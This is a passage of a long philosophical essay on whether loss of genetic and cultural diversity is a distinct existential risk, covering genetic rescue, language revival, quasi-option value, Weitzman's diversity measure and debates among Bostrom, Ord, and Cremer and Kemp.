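Conservationists have already restored genetic diversity in several animals, most easily where living relatives still had it. *Genome engineering in biodiversity conservation and restoration* (van Oosterhout, Supple and colleagues, 2025) describes the Florida panther, which numbered at most 50 by the 1990s and had many inherited defects. In 1995 managers released eight females from Texas. The defects became less common and the population grew. In Scandinavia, a single wolf that arrived from the Finnish-Russian population had a similar effect on a pack descended from two animals.

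Scientists have also recovered lost diversity from frozen cells. In 2020 they cloned a black-footed ferret from cells stored since 1988, whose donor had no living descendants. Another clone from the same cells gave birth in 2024. Van Oosterhout and colleagues want to copy lost gene variants from museum specimens into living animals. One candidate is the orange-bellied parrot, which has lost variants of immune genes that help birds detect bacteria. One study predicts that the parrot will be extinct by 2038.

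Several of the paper's contributors work for Colossal, which develops this technology, or for its foundation, but they are still fairly cautious. They say that it is not a "silver bullet" and may help only some species. For most wild animals, biologists know little about which variants help them survive, and birds are especially hard to edit. One of the paper's more hopeful examples is the American chestnut, whose forests have not returned more than a century after botanists noticed the blight fungus. Researchers made some chestnuts resistant with a gene from wheat, but the example looks weaker now. In December 2023 the American Chestnut Foundation withdrew its support for those trees because they performed poorly and came from a different line than researchers had thought.

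Delay makes restoration harder because populations that have shrunk keep losing variants even after their numbers recover. Van Oosterhout and colleagues call this drift debt. The pink pigeon of Mauritius increased from about ten wild birds in 1990 to more than 600, yet it lost diversity throughout the recovery, and population models predict that it will die out within 50 to 100 years without new genes. Those genes survive in zoo birds descended from 12 that conservationists caught between 1976 and 1981.

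Restoring a lost variant can reduce diversity. If a useful edited variant spreads from a few animals, the DNA around it spreads too and displaces other versions of that DNA. Less diversity is lost when the variant spreads slowly through a growing population, because reproduction has more time to reshuffle the neighbouring DNA. Clinics restoring a human variant could avoid most of this loss by editing it into the embryos of many unrelated couples instead of cloning one donor.

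### Why Hebrew came back and Irish mostly didn't

Nobody had raised children in Hebrew for about 1,700 years when Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his wife brought up their son (born in 1882) in Jerusalem to speak only Hebrew. Schools in Jewish farming settlements soon began teaching in Hebrew, and by the end of the First World War about 40% of Jews in Palestine gave it as their main language. Millions of people now speak it as their first language.

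The revivalists of spoken Hebrew had an unusually good record to work from. Jews had continued to pray, study and write letters in Hebrew, so many adults could already read it. Immigrants from Russia, Yemen and elsewhere also had a practical reason to speak it, because they had no other language in common.

Irish was better preserved than Hebrew, since people still spoke it as their first language when Ireland became independent in 1922. The new state made it compulsory in schools and paid for teachers. In the 2022 census about 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it every day outside education. Nearly everyone already spoke English, so they didn't need Irish in daily life. Cornish lost its last native speakers around 1800. Enthusiasts have been trying to revive it since 1904, but fewer than 600 people named it as their main language in the 2021 census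 of England and Wales.

Wanting to restore a lost language isn't enough when the record of it is poor. The surviving word lists from Tasmania contain too little to reconstruct any one of the island's original languages, so Aboriginal Tasmanians have built a new one, palawa kani, from what is left of several.

Even a successful revival may produce a language different from the original. The linguist Ghil'ad Zuckermann argues that modern Israeli speech is a hybrid of Hebrew with Yiddish and other languages that the revivalists grew up speaking. The difference would matter to someone who valued ancient Hebrew for being unlike any other language, though hardly to people who wanted a common language. Reviving a language also doesn't restore practical knowledge that nobody wrote down. For example, a dictionary may give the name of a medicinal plant without explaining how to prepare it.

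### Relearning a way of life

People learn many skills by watching and practising, so written accounts often leave out what a beginner most needs. By the 1970s no Hawaiian could navigate the open ocean by the old methods of reading stars and waves. In 1976 Mau Piailug, a navigator from the Micronesian island of Satawal, guided the canoe *Hōkūleʻa* from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments. He later taught Hawaiians, one of whom, Nainoa Thompson, made the voyage himself in 1980. The Hawaiians recovered the skill from a distant neighbour, just as the hungry farmers could relearn fallow from the next valley. If the people of Satawal had given up their methods a generation earlier, the Hawaiians would have had to rediscover the skill by experimenting at sea.

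Farmers around Lake Titicaca once grew crops on raised beds between canals, which held water and protected the plants from frost. In the 1980s archaeologists worked out the method from the remains and helped villagers rebuild some of the fields. The first harvests were good, but the beds took a lot of work, and most villagers, who now had other ways to earn a living, later abandoned them. People could revive the technique from its remains, but the society in which it had been worth the labour no longer existed.

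### When nobody wants it back

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill describes value lock-in as an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. A population or regime that no longer values what it has lost won't restore it, however good the records are.

One of MacAskill's examples is ancient China, where rival schools of thought competed until the Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BCE and suppressed most of them. The Han dynasty later made Confucianism the official doctrine. The Mohists, who taught equal concern for everyone, disappeared as a movement. Some of their writings survived in a collection of Daoist texts, but hardly anybody wanted to use them for most of two thousand years, until scholars began to take a serious interest in them again in the eighteenth century.

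The Mohist texts could easily have been lost in that time. Even temporary indifference therefore causes a permanent loss if it outlasts the records. Frozen cells might last only a few weeks without liquid nitrogen.

People outside a lock-in can end it when those inside cannot. From 1948 until the mid-1960s, the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Geneticists in other countries kept working, so Soviet biologists could rejoin an active field once the policy changed. Under the kind of world government Caplan fears, genetics might have been suppressed everywhere, leaving biologists with only old books to restart from.

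In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make lock-in far more durable. Human rulers die and their successors reinterpret their wishes, whereas AI systems could store a detailed statement of a regime's values and enforce it for millions of years. Their argument is about what would be technically possible, and it assumes that no rival or accident destroys the system. A milder form of lock-in needs no enforcement. In the model by Qiu and colleagues, people grow so confident in a shared belief that new evidence hardly changes their minds. They could, for example, become this confident that a lost practice was worthless.

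Even without lock-in, few parents would have an embryo edited to restore a lost gene variant that had no known use. If a new disease arrived and the variant protected against it, parents would want the variant very much, but editing embryos wouldn't protect anyone already alive. Only people planning for the whole population would have a reason to restore the variant before the disease arrived.

### What waiting is worth

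If a decision may cause a permanent loss, people can gain by postponing it until they know more. Economists measure this gain as quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information that people gain by delaying a commitment they can't undo. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land, and showed that the chance to learn adds to the value of preserving it. Quasi-option value exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and people have an opportunity to learn.

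Suppose clinics everywhere could remove a certain gene variant. Removing it now yields a benefit of 30. The variant has a 0.2 chance of proving to be worth 100, and otherwise it is worth nothing. If the clinics wait to find out and then remove it, the benefit is only 25, because some children will have missed out in the meantime.

| Decision | Variant proves valuable (0.2) | Variant proves worthless (0.8) | Expected value |
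|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then remove it | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wait, learn, and then choose | 100 | 25 | 40 |

If the clinics wait and learn nothing, their best choice is to remove the variant, which is worth 25, because keeping it would be worth only 20 on average. If they wait and do learn, waiting is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 25 = 40. The quasi-option value is the difference, 40 − 25 = 15.

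Waiting is therefore worth 40, compared with 30 for removing the variant at once, although removing it at once would be better if there were nothing to learn. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger 2014) distinguishes the quasi-option value, which is the value of learning if people preserve what they have, from a second option value, which is the net advantage of preserving it. In this example the clinics gain 15 from learning and lose 5 by starting late, so the net advantage is 10.

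The result depends on how much the clinics can find out. If the variant is valuable and they have a chance d of discovering this while they wait, waiting is worth 25 + 15d, which exceeds 30 only if d is more than one in three. That chance is hard to reach when the variant's value depends on a disease that may not appear for centuries. A long delay with no research, or with research that can't answer the question, is worth 5 less than not waiting.

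Reliable restoration would also weaken the case for waiting. Suppose that if the variant proved valuable, scientists would have a chance r of restoring it in time, which would give people the full 100 instead of 30. Removing it now would then be worth 30 + 14r, which beats waiting only if r is above about 71%. Nobody could honestly claim odds that high for a human gene variant today.

### The price of keeping the choice open

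In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes that regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the example, the clinics give up 5 for that option by starting late.

The harm to people from waiting is also irreversible. If an edit would protect one in a thousand of the 130 million children born each year from a serious disease, a worldwide wait of twenty years would leave 2.6 million people unprotected, and nobody could go back and edit them as embryos. By Sunstein's reasoning about time, the decision to wait is as irreversible as the decision to act. A delay can also outlast its purpose. The clause that keeps American regulators from considering edited embryos began in a one-year spending bill, and Congress has kept renewing it.

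Waiting usually leaves more choices open. Clinics that wait twenty years can still edit the next generation, but if they have removed a variant from everyone, they may have no way to put it back. That advantage has to outweigh the harm to people who go without the edit in the meantime, so a delay is easier to defend when it is short and researchers use it to learn something.

### Petre's condition

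Petre (2015), in *Genetics, Justice and Future Generations*, argues for a stricter test, under which altering the genomes of future people is justified only if someone can reverse or alter the change whenever the need arises. Part of her concern is that such changes could reduce the diversity of the gene pool and so harm later generations' health. She considers objections about safety, the difference between individuals and populations, natural mutations, whether technology deserves special treatment, deliberate efforts to increase diversity, and the harm that editing could prevent.

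Whether a genetic edit is reversible depends on whether we mean in the edited person, in their children, or in the whole population. Doctors can't undo an edit in every cell of an adult, so requiring reversibility in the edited person would forbid all heritable editing. An edit on one of two copies of a gene passes to about half of the person's children, and a clinic could select embryos without it. In the population, an edit is reversible for as long as enough people carry the alternatives.

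One couple's decision changes at most two of the 16 billion copies of a gene, so protecting the gene pool is no reason to apply the test to each couple separately. Natural mutations make applying it to each couple even harder to defend. Every child is born with dozens of new mutations that nobody planned or can undo. Older fathers pass on more of them than younger fathers do, and nobody requires older fathers to have a plan for reversing them. *The Ethics of Germline Gene Editing* points out that mutations enter the human germline all the time, and questions whether a few more would be a serious enough risk to rule out editing. *Genome editing and assisted reproduction* likewise questions the assumption that changes are exceptional because people made them with technology.

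However, these objections don't address the worry about diversity. Natural mutations add variety because they are scattered across the genome and differ from child to child, whereas clinics that all follow one guideline would repeatedly make the same change. The reason to treat editing differently is that it can be uniform, which would also be true of embryo selection if every clinic selected against the same variant.

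*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* quotes scientists who warned in 2015 that inherited changes "could have unpredictable effects on future generations". Editing tools have since become more accurate, which reduces the risk of unintended changes, but even a perfectly accurate edit could remove a variant that people later need.

Preventing harm is a strong reason to exempt some edits from Petre's condition. For the few couples who would pass a severe disease to every embryo, an edit could replace the harmful variant with the version that nearly everyone else has. Such edits are far too rare to threaten the variant's survival, and hardly anyone would want it back if it disappeared. The condition makes much more sense for a national programme or a worldwide guideline, where planners could be required to show that enough living carriers would remain.

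Deliberate efforts to increase diversity raise the most awkward problem for her. Gyngell wants to use engineering to improve the gene pool of the whole species, and one way to do so would be to restore a lost variant. Unless mutation produced the variant again, people could restore it only by editing or cloning embryos, so reversing the loss depends on the technology that the condition restricts. A country that banned all work on embryo editing would prevent its clinics from reducing its existing diversity, but it could not replace a variant lost in an epidemic or a war.

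## Whether loss of diversity is a distinct kind of risk

The loss of a gene variant or way of life might be irreversible but bad only because of the deaths it leads to. In that case, planners who correctly estimate the chance that a plague, famine or war kills everyone have already counted the harm. If the loss is bad in some other way, their estimates leave something out. Whether loss of diversity is a distinct risk therefore depends on why diversity matters. It may protect people from shared threats, help them discover their mistakes, or be worth having for its own sake.

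### The insurance argument

1. Humanity will face threats that nobody can foresee.
2. A threat is less likely to defeat everyone if people differ in ways that affect how they cope with it.
3. It would be a very great harm if a threat defeated everyone.
4. So losing those differences is bad, because it makes that harm more likely.

Most of the evidence for the second premise comes from evolutionary rescue and the history of failed societies. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why people scattered across the world, in different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not be a sufficient explanation by itself. If people had become uniform, that would be part of the explanation. Bostrom mentions a related possibility, an irreversible decline of the human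 gene pool, as one reason civilization might never recover from a collapse. He lists it only as something a scenario might assume.

As with the monkeyflowers, only differences relevant to the threat help, so a thousand languages protect nobody from a virus.

### The correction argument

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted people to try different "experiments of living", so that they could see in practice which ways of life were worth having. He feared that people who had not seen diversity for some time would soon be unable to imagine it. His reasoning supports the following argument:

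1. Nearly everyone may agree about something and be wrong, either about the facts or about what is worth wanting.
2. People often discover such mistakes by seeing others who chose differently.
3. If everybody makes the same choice, there is nobody to compare with.
4. So a loss of variety makes shared mistakes harder to discover, and may make them permanent.

The Quakers, a small Protestant group, ran an experiment of this kind. In 1776, when slavery was legal in all thirteen American colonies, the Quakers of the Philadelphia region forbade their members to own slaves. Their farms and businesses carried on, which weakened the claim that slavery was necessary. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee that began campaigning against the slave trade in 1787 were Quakers. Enslaved people already knew that slavery was wrong, but the Quakers' example was harder for slave owners to dismiss.

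Bostrom gives a more general reason to stay able to correct mistakes. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed the best possible but turned out to be badly flawed. He concludes that people who are deeply unsure of their ultimate aims should preserve their ability to recognise what is valuable and to change course. This resembles quasi-option value, except that people may also learn that they were wrong about what counts as a benefit.

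Bostrom's list of what humanity needs for this includes better judgement, more technology and more coordination, but not variety, so the second premise needs separate support. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), a critique of how scholars study existential risk, relies on the theorem about diverse groups that the mathematician Abigail Thompson called trivial. Cases like the Quakers' are better evidence. They show that variety can help people find a mistake, though people also find mistakes by argument and imagination.

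### The intrinsic-value argument

1. Some things are worth having for their own sake, whether or not anyone needs them.
2. Variety among people or peoples is one of those things.
3. So losing it is bad, even if no threat ever arrives and nobody has made a mistake.

Governments seem to endorse the second premise. In 2001, UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity*, which calls the defence of cultural diversity "an ethical imperative". But most of the reasons it gives are about usefulness. It says that diversity is a source of innovation and creativity, and that it widens everyone's options. UNESCO's summary of the declaration's aims describes diversity as "a process guaranteeing the survival of humanity", which is the insurance argument. Although the declaration is good evidence that governments think cultural diversity deserves protection,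 it is weak evidence that they value it for its own sake.

Bostrom suggests how someone could act on the intrinsic-value argument without being sure of it. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity and have no other effect on any being that matters morally. A planner who is unsure whether biodiversity has value for its own sake still has a reason to prevent the event, because she knows the loss would do no good. The same reasoning applies to human variety if losing it brings no benefit. Most real losses do bring a benefit, such as fewer sick children, so she must decide how much weight to give a value that may not exist.

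People also easily confuse variety with the things that vary. The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, thinks people owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project, which includes their own cultural traditions. This loyalty gives Welsh speakers a reason to keep Welsh alive, but the reason would be just as good if Welsh were almost identical to another language. The economist Weitzman (1993) remarks in *What to Preserve?* that people who say they want to save the whooping crane for the sake of diversity often mean that it is beautiful or majestic. He uses "diversity" only to mean how different the members of a group are from one another.

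### Weitzman's measure of diversity

In *On Diversity*, Weitzman (1992) proposed a way to measure this. He starts with the distance between each pair in a set, which might be a genetic distance between species or some estimate of how far apart two cultures are. The diversity V of a set S is then

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)],

where d is the distance from member i to its closest relative among the others. To use the formula, remove one member, take the diversity of those that remain, and add the removed member's distance from its closest relative. Do this for each member in turn and keep the largest total.

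Suppose that, of three peoples, the hill people and the valley people are similar, at a distance of 2, while the islanders are at a distance of 10 from both. If a single people has a diversity of 0, two peoples have a diversity equal to the distance between them. The diversity of all three is then the diversity of the valley people and the islanders, which is 10, plus the hill people's distance from their closest relative, which is 2, for a total of 12. Setting aside the islanders instead gives 2 + 10, which is also 12.

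| Peoples that survive | Diversity | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 12 | 0 |
| Valley people and islanders | 10 | 2 |
| Hill people and valley people | 2 | 10 |

Losing the islanders therefore reduces diversity five times as much as losing the hill people, although the two losses would be equal in a simple count.

Weitzman applied the measure to the fifteen living species of crane, using genetic distances and experts' rough guesses of extinction risk. The experts gave the whooping crane a 35% chance of dying out in the wild within fifty years, and the sandhill crane only 1%. But the sandhill has no close relatives, while the whooping crane has several, so a small reduction in the sandhill's chance of extinction would preserve more than twice as much expected diversity as the same reduction for the whooping crane.

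His result for the two African crowned cranes is stranger, because expected diversity would rise if conservationists could shift some protection from the more endangered species to the safer one. The two species are fairly closely related to each other and very distantly related to all other cranes. The black crowned crane had a 19% chance of extinction and the grey crowned crane 6%, so the chance of losing both was 1.14%. Raising the black's risk by one percentage point and lowering the grey's by the same amount would reduce the chance of losing both to 1%.

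This rule would be repugnant if applied to peoples. A planner who cared only about V would take protection from an endangered people and give it to a safer one that resembles it. If two peoples were identical, she would count the destruction of one as no loss. Weitzman avoids this problem for cranes by treating diversity as one of several values that planners can add together. The murder of a people is wrong mainly because of what it does to the victims, so anyone who values human variety for its own sake must also treat it as one value among several.

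The measure has technical problems too. Dowden (2011), in *An axiomatic approach to diversity*, gives examples where it ranks sets oddly, and proves that one requirement for such a measure contradicts three others that seem equally reasonable. He also distinguishes the diversity of a group's members from the diversity of the features they have between them. Suppose the hill people know remedies 1 to 5, the valley people know 1 to 4 and 6, and the islanders know only remedy 1. The hill and valley peoples know six remedies between them, while the hill people and the islanders know five. Someone who could save only one of these pairs of medical traditions would choose hill and valley to keep more remedies as insurance, or hill and island to keep traditions that differ more from each other.

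### Counting the same harm twice

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes existential risks from risk factors. An engineered plague is an existential risk because it could destroy humanity's potential directly, while a great-power war is mainly a risk factor because it would make other catastrophes more likely. If human diversity matters only because it helps people survive or avoid later mistakes, its loss is also a risk factor, and planners who list it as a separate risk will count the same harm twice.

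Suppose a plague has a 10% chance of striking this century, and that it would kill everyone in 1% of cases if people stayed varied and in 5% if they became uniform. Uniformity then raises the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.5%. A planner who adds a separate 0.4% for loss of diversity to the 0.5% for plague counts that increase twice and gets 0.9% instead of 0.5%.

Uniformity can be important even if it is classed as a risk factor. If it added 0.4 percentage points to the risk from each of ten separate threats, it would account for about four-fifths of the total risk.

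On the insurance argument, loss of diversity is almost entirely a risk factor, because it harms people only by making them less likely to withstand some threat. The exception would be a loss so severe that it made extinction certain. Humanity's potential would then be lost at that moment, even if the last people died centuries later.

The correction argument is only partly about the risk of collapse. Some shared mistakes end in collapse, and planners can count them as collapses, but others might leave everyone alive and comfortable, yet permanently much worse off than they could have been. Bostrom includes such outcomes among existential catastrophes if humanity reaches a very advanced level of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In a varied world, the mistake might last only until people noticed that their neighbours were doing better. Uniformity could make the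 flaw irremediable, in which case the loss of variety would be part of the catastrophe as well as a cause of it.

Someone might see a loss in uniformity even if everyone made the same choice and it happened to be the best one, leaving no mistake for variety to correct. Mill would object to such uniformity because he thought that people develop their judgement by choosing, and that someone who merely follows custom makes no choice. His objection is about the value of judgement, which people could still exercise in a fairly uniform world.

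The intrinsic-value argument treats the loss of diversity itself as the harm, so it does not reduce to a concern about other risks. That makes the loss a distinct kind of risk, but to be existential it would also have to be drastic, and neither UNESCO's declaration nor Weitzman's measure shows how much diversity is worth compared with, say, an extra year of healthy life for everyone.

Cremer and Kemp reject Ord's division because they think nobody understands societies well enough to make it. To call something a direct risk, researchers need an account of how it could kill everyone, which is easiest to provide for speculative threats. Cremer and Kemp would instead ask how much a process raises the overall chance of extinction, and by what plausible routes. That question suits loss of diversity better, because loss of diversity kills nobody by itself. But a planner could still count the extra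 risk twice, under both plague and loss of diversity.

### Who decides what humanity's potential is

Defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's potential requires deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential definitions express the values of a small group, who hope for a future of advanced technology, enhanced humans and enormous populations in space. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put the two in the same category.

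What counts as a loss of variety depends on the definition. In Bostrom's scheme, a future in which thousands of different peoples kept roughly today's technology forever would be a failure, while one in which a single uniform civilization spread through the galaxy might be a success. Someone who cared most about cultural traditions could reasonably rank these futures the other way round.

Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then discuss at length what to aim for, in what he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't know which risks to remove until they know what they are protecting. Loss of variety illustrates this difficulty. If everyone adopted the same genes or institutions for safety, the people taking part in the Long Reflection would already be alike, and might not miss what had been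 lost.

They recommend separating the scientific study of extinction from the ethical question of which futures are good, and letting citizens' assemblies help decide which risks to take. Under this division, the insurance argument belongs mostly to the science and the intrinsic-value argument mostly to the ethics. The correction argument belongs to both, because it concerns how people discover mistakes and which outcomes count as mistakes.

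Deliberation among many kinds of people seems the fairest way to settle the ethical part of this question, but a majority could vote to make everyone alike, and their descendants would probably approve. So people would have to hold the debate before the loss, and minorities would need rights that a majority couldn't vote away.

### Variety that nobody should want

Human variety includes Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the brain, and customs such as slavery and child marriage. If variety is good, ending them may seem a loss. Under the insurance argument, a difference is worth keeping only if the protection it might offer justifies the harm it does. Mill defended only experiments in living that don't injure others. People who value variety for its own sake must either say that some kinds don't count, or accept that a cure for Huntington's would destroy something of value,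 though the benefit would far outweigh the loss.

UNESCO's declaration states that nobody may use diversity as a reason to infringe human rights. It also gives people a right to take part in the cultural life of their choice, which implies that they may leave the culture they were born into. Universal rights make societies more alike in one respect, but they also protect people who want to keep a minority language or religion.

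The correction argument matters where people disagree about what counts as a disease. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. If a reliable genetic test for it had existed (none does), and clinics everywhere had followed the official manual, parents might have made gay people much rarer before psychiatrists realised their mistake.

### A child's interests and the species'

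Keeping a genetic variant for the sake of the species may make some children ill. One copy of the sickle-cell variant gives substantial protection against severe malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Where the variant makes up 10% of the copies of its gene, about 18% of children are born with one copy and 1% with two, so 18 children are protected for each one who becomes ill. Even so, a state that made parents accept the illness for the sake of that protection would be sacrificing their child to protect strangers.

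In this case, clinics could largely avoid the conflict. If both parents carry one copy, about a quarter of their embryos will have two. Clinics could set aside those embryos and treat embryos with one copy like any others. Even if every couple did this and malaria no longer gave carriers an advantage, the variant would take at least ten generations to become half as common.

The conflict is harder to avoid when a single copy of the useful variant is a burden. If parents could have edited the variant out and didn't, their child can complain that they could have been healthier. But if the parents' only alternative was to choose another embryo, the child would never have existed had they done so. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It weakens the child's complaint, but it doesn't give a state the right to stop parents from choosing a healthier embryo.

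Cultures have similar conflicts. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade on grounds of religious freedom. Justice William Douglas objected that the children should have a say, since one of them might want to become a pianist or an astronaut. Treating the Amish as humanity's insurance means relying partly on children who had little schooling and no choice about it. It would be fairer to rely on adults who chose to stay and had a real chance to leave. The community would lose some members, but it might still survive, since most young Amish choose to join the church.

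### When many independent actors are a danger

Variety can also increase risk, by the same arithmetic that made 200 independent cultures so much safer than ten. If each of 200 independent groups had a 1% chance of destroying civilization, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a technology that is easy to make, does extremely widespread harm and allows no effective defence. If enough people had access to it, somebody would use it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball, but they need material that is rare and expensive to produce. In 2019 he developed the idea into the vulnerable world hypothesis. According to Cremer and Kemp, the remedies he considers are strong global governance, preventive policing and constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps with compulsory wearable cameras and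 microphones.

They reply that such a system could create a lasting tyranny, and that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They would prefer to stop people from developing the most dangerous technologies, and point out that a 1976 treaty against using weather modification as a weapon seems to have curtailed research on it.

Neither remedy requires people to be alike, and making people alike would work badly. If one person in a million would use a black-ball weapon, there are about 8,000 such people alive today. A uniform upbringing that cut the share tenfold would still leave about 800. Controls on a few rare materials work regardless of people's genes or language. The hypothesis therefore gives good reason to restrict access to certain weapons but little reason to accept uniformity. However, a body that could inspect every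 laboratory on Earth might also be able to impose one culture, which is the danger Caplan describes.

### Keeping human biology as it is

A government could try to protect today's genetic diversity by permanently banning heritable changes to human genes. On Bostrom's view, such a ban might itself be an existential catastrophe, because people with those changes might have had much better lives.

The case for variety doesn't support a permanent worldwide ban. If the correction argument is right, it would be best for some people to change and others not to, since otherwise nobody could compare the results. A permanent worldwide ban would prevent that comparison, and so would giving everyone the same edit. A temporary or local ban avoids this problem.

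Cremer and Kemp question whether becoming something other than human is part of humanity's potential. They regard it as a niche ideal, and cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. But a minority may be right, and the correction argument depends on that possibility. Their more serious worry is that an enhanced elite might come to rule everyone else. The unenhanced would then survive and could be compared with the enhanced, but they might not be free to act on the comparison.

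### Three test cases

The three arguments give different verdicts on the following imaginary worlds.

| World | Insurance | Correction | Intrinsic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is healthy but nearly identical | High risk from new diseases | Weaker, if people also think alike | A large loss already |
| There is one culture, with perfect archives of all the others | Moderate risk, if people can relearn old practices in time | Much weaker | A loss, unless records count |
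| There are many cultures that share one vulnerability | High risk from that one cause | Mostly intact | No loss yet |

The insurance argument counts against a world of healthy, nearly identical people only if medicine could not stop every possible disease. If it could, anyone who still thought that something had been lost would have to rely on one of the other two arguments. By Weitzman's measure, a world of exact copies is no more diverse than a single person, but it still contains billions of lives, each of which matters to the person living it. Such a world would be worse than today's in one respect, but it would be an existential catastrophe only if the lack of variety also ruined its future or left its people unable to correct a serious mistake.

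The world with perfect archives has kept every remedy and recipe, so Dowden's count of features shows no loss. Weitzman's measure gives the lowest possible diversity, because only one culture is still alive. The archives would be useful after a failed harvest if people had time to learn from them, but they would be less useful for discovering mistakes. A farmer could read that other peoples once rested their fields, but he couldn't see how the practice worked in this year's climate, or argue with anyone who still believed in it.

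In the world with a shared vulnerability, people speak thousands of languages and follow hundreds of religions, but they all depend on the same few fertiliser plants. Cultural diversity would be as high as ever by Weitzman's measure, yet one breakdown could starve everyone. Separate fertiliser supplies would protect towns better than cultural differences would. Planners who saw this as a problem of diversity might spend their money on endangered languages when people needed another source of fertiliser. Modern institutions could create a similar weakness, since Sienicki and Sienicki warn that failures may become correlated if essential institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure.
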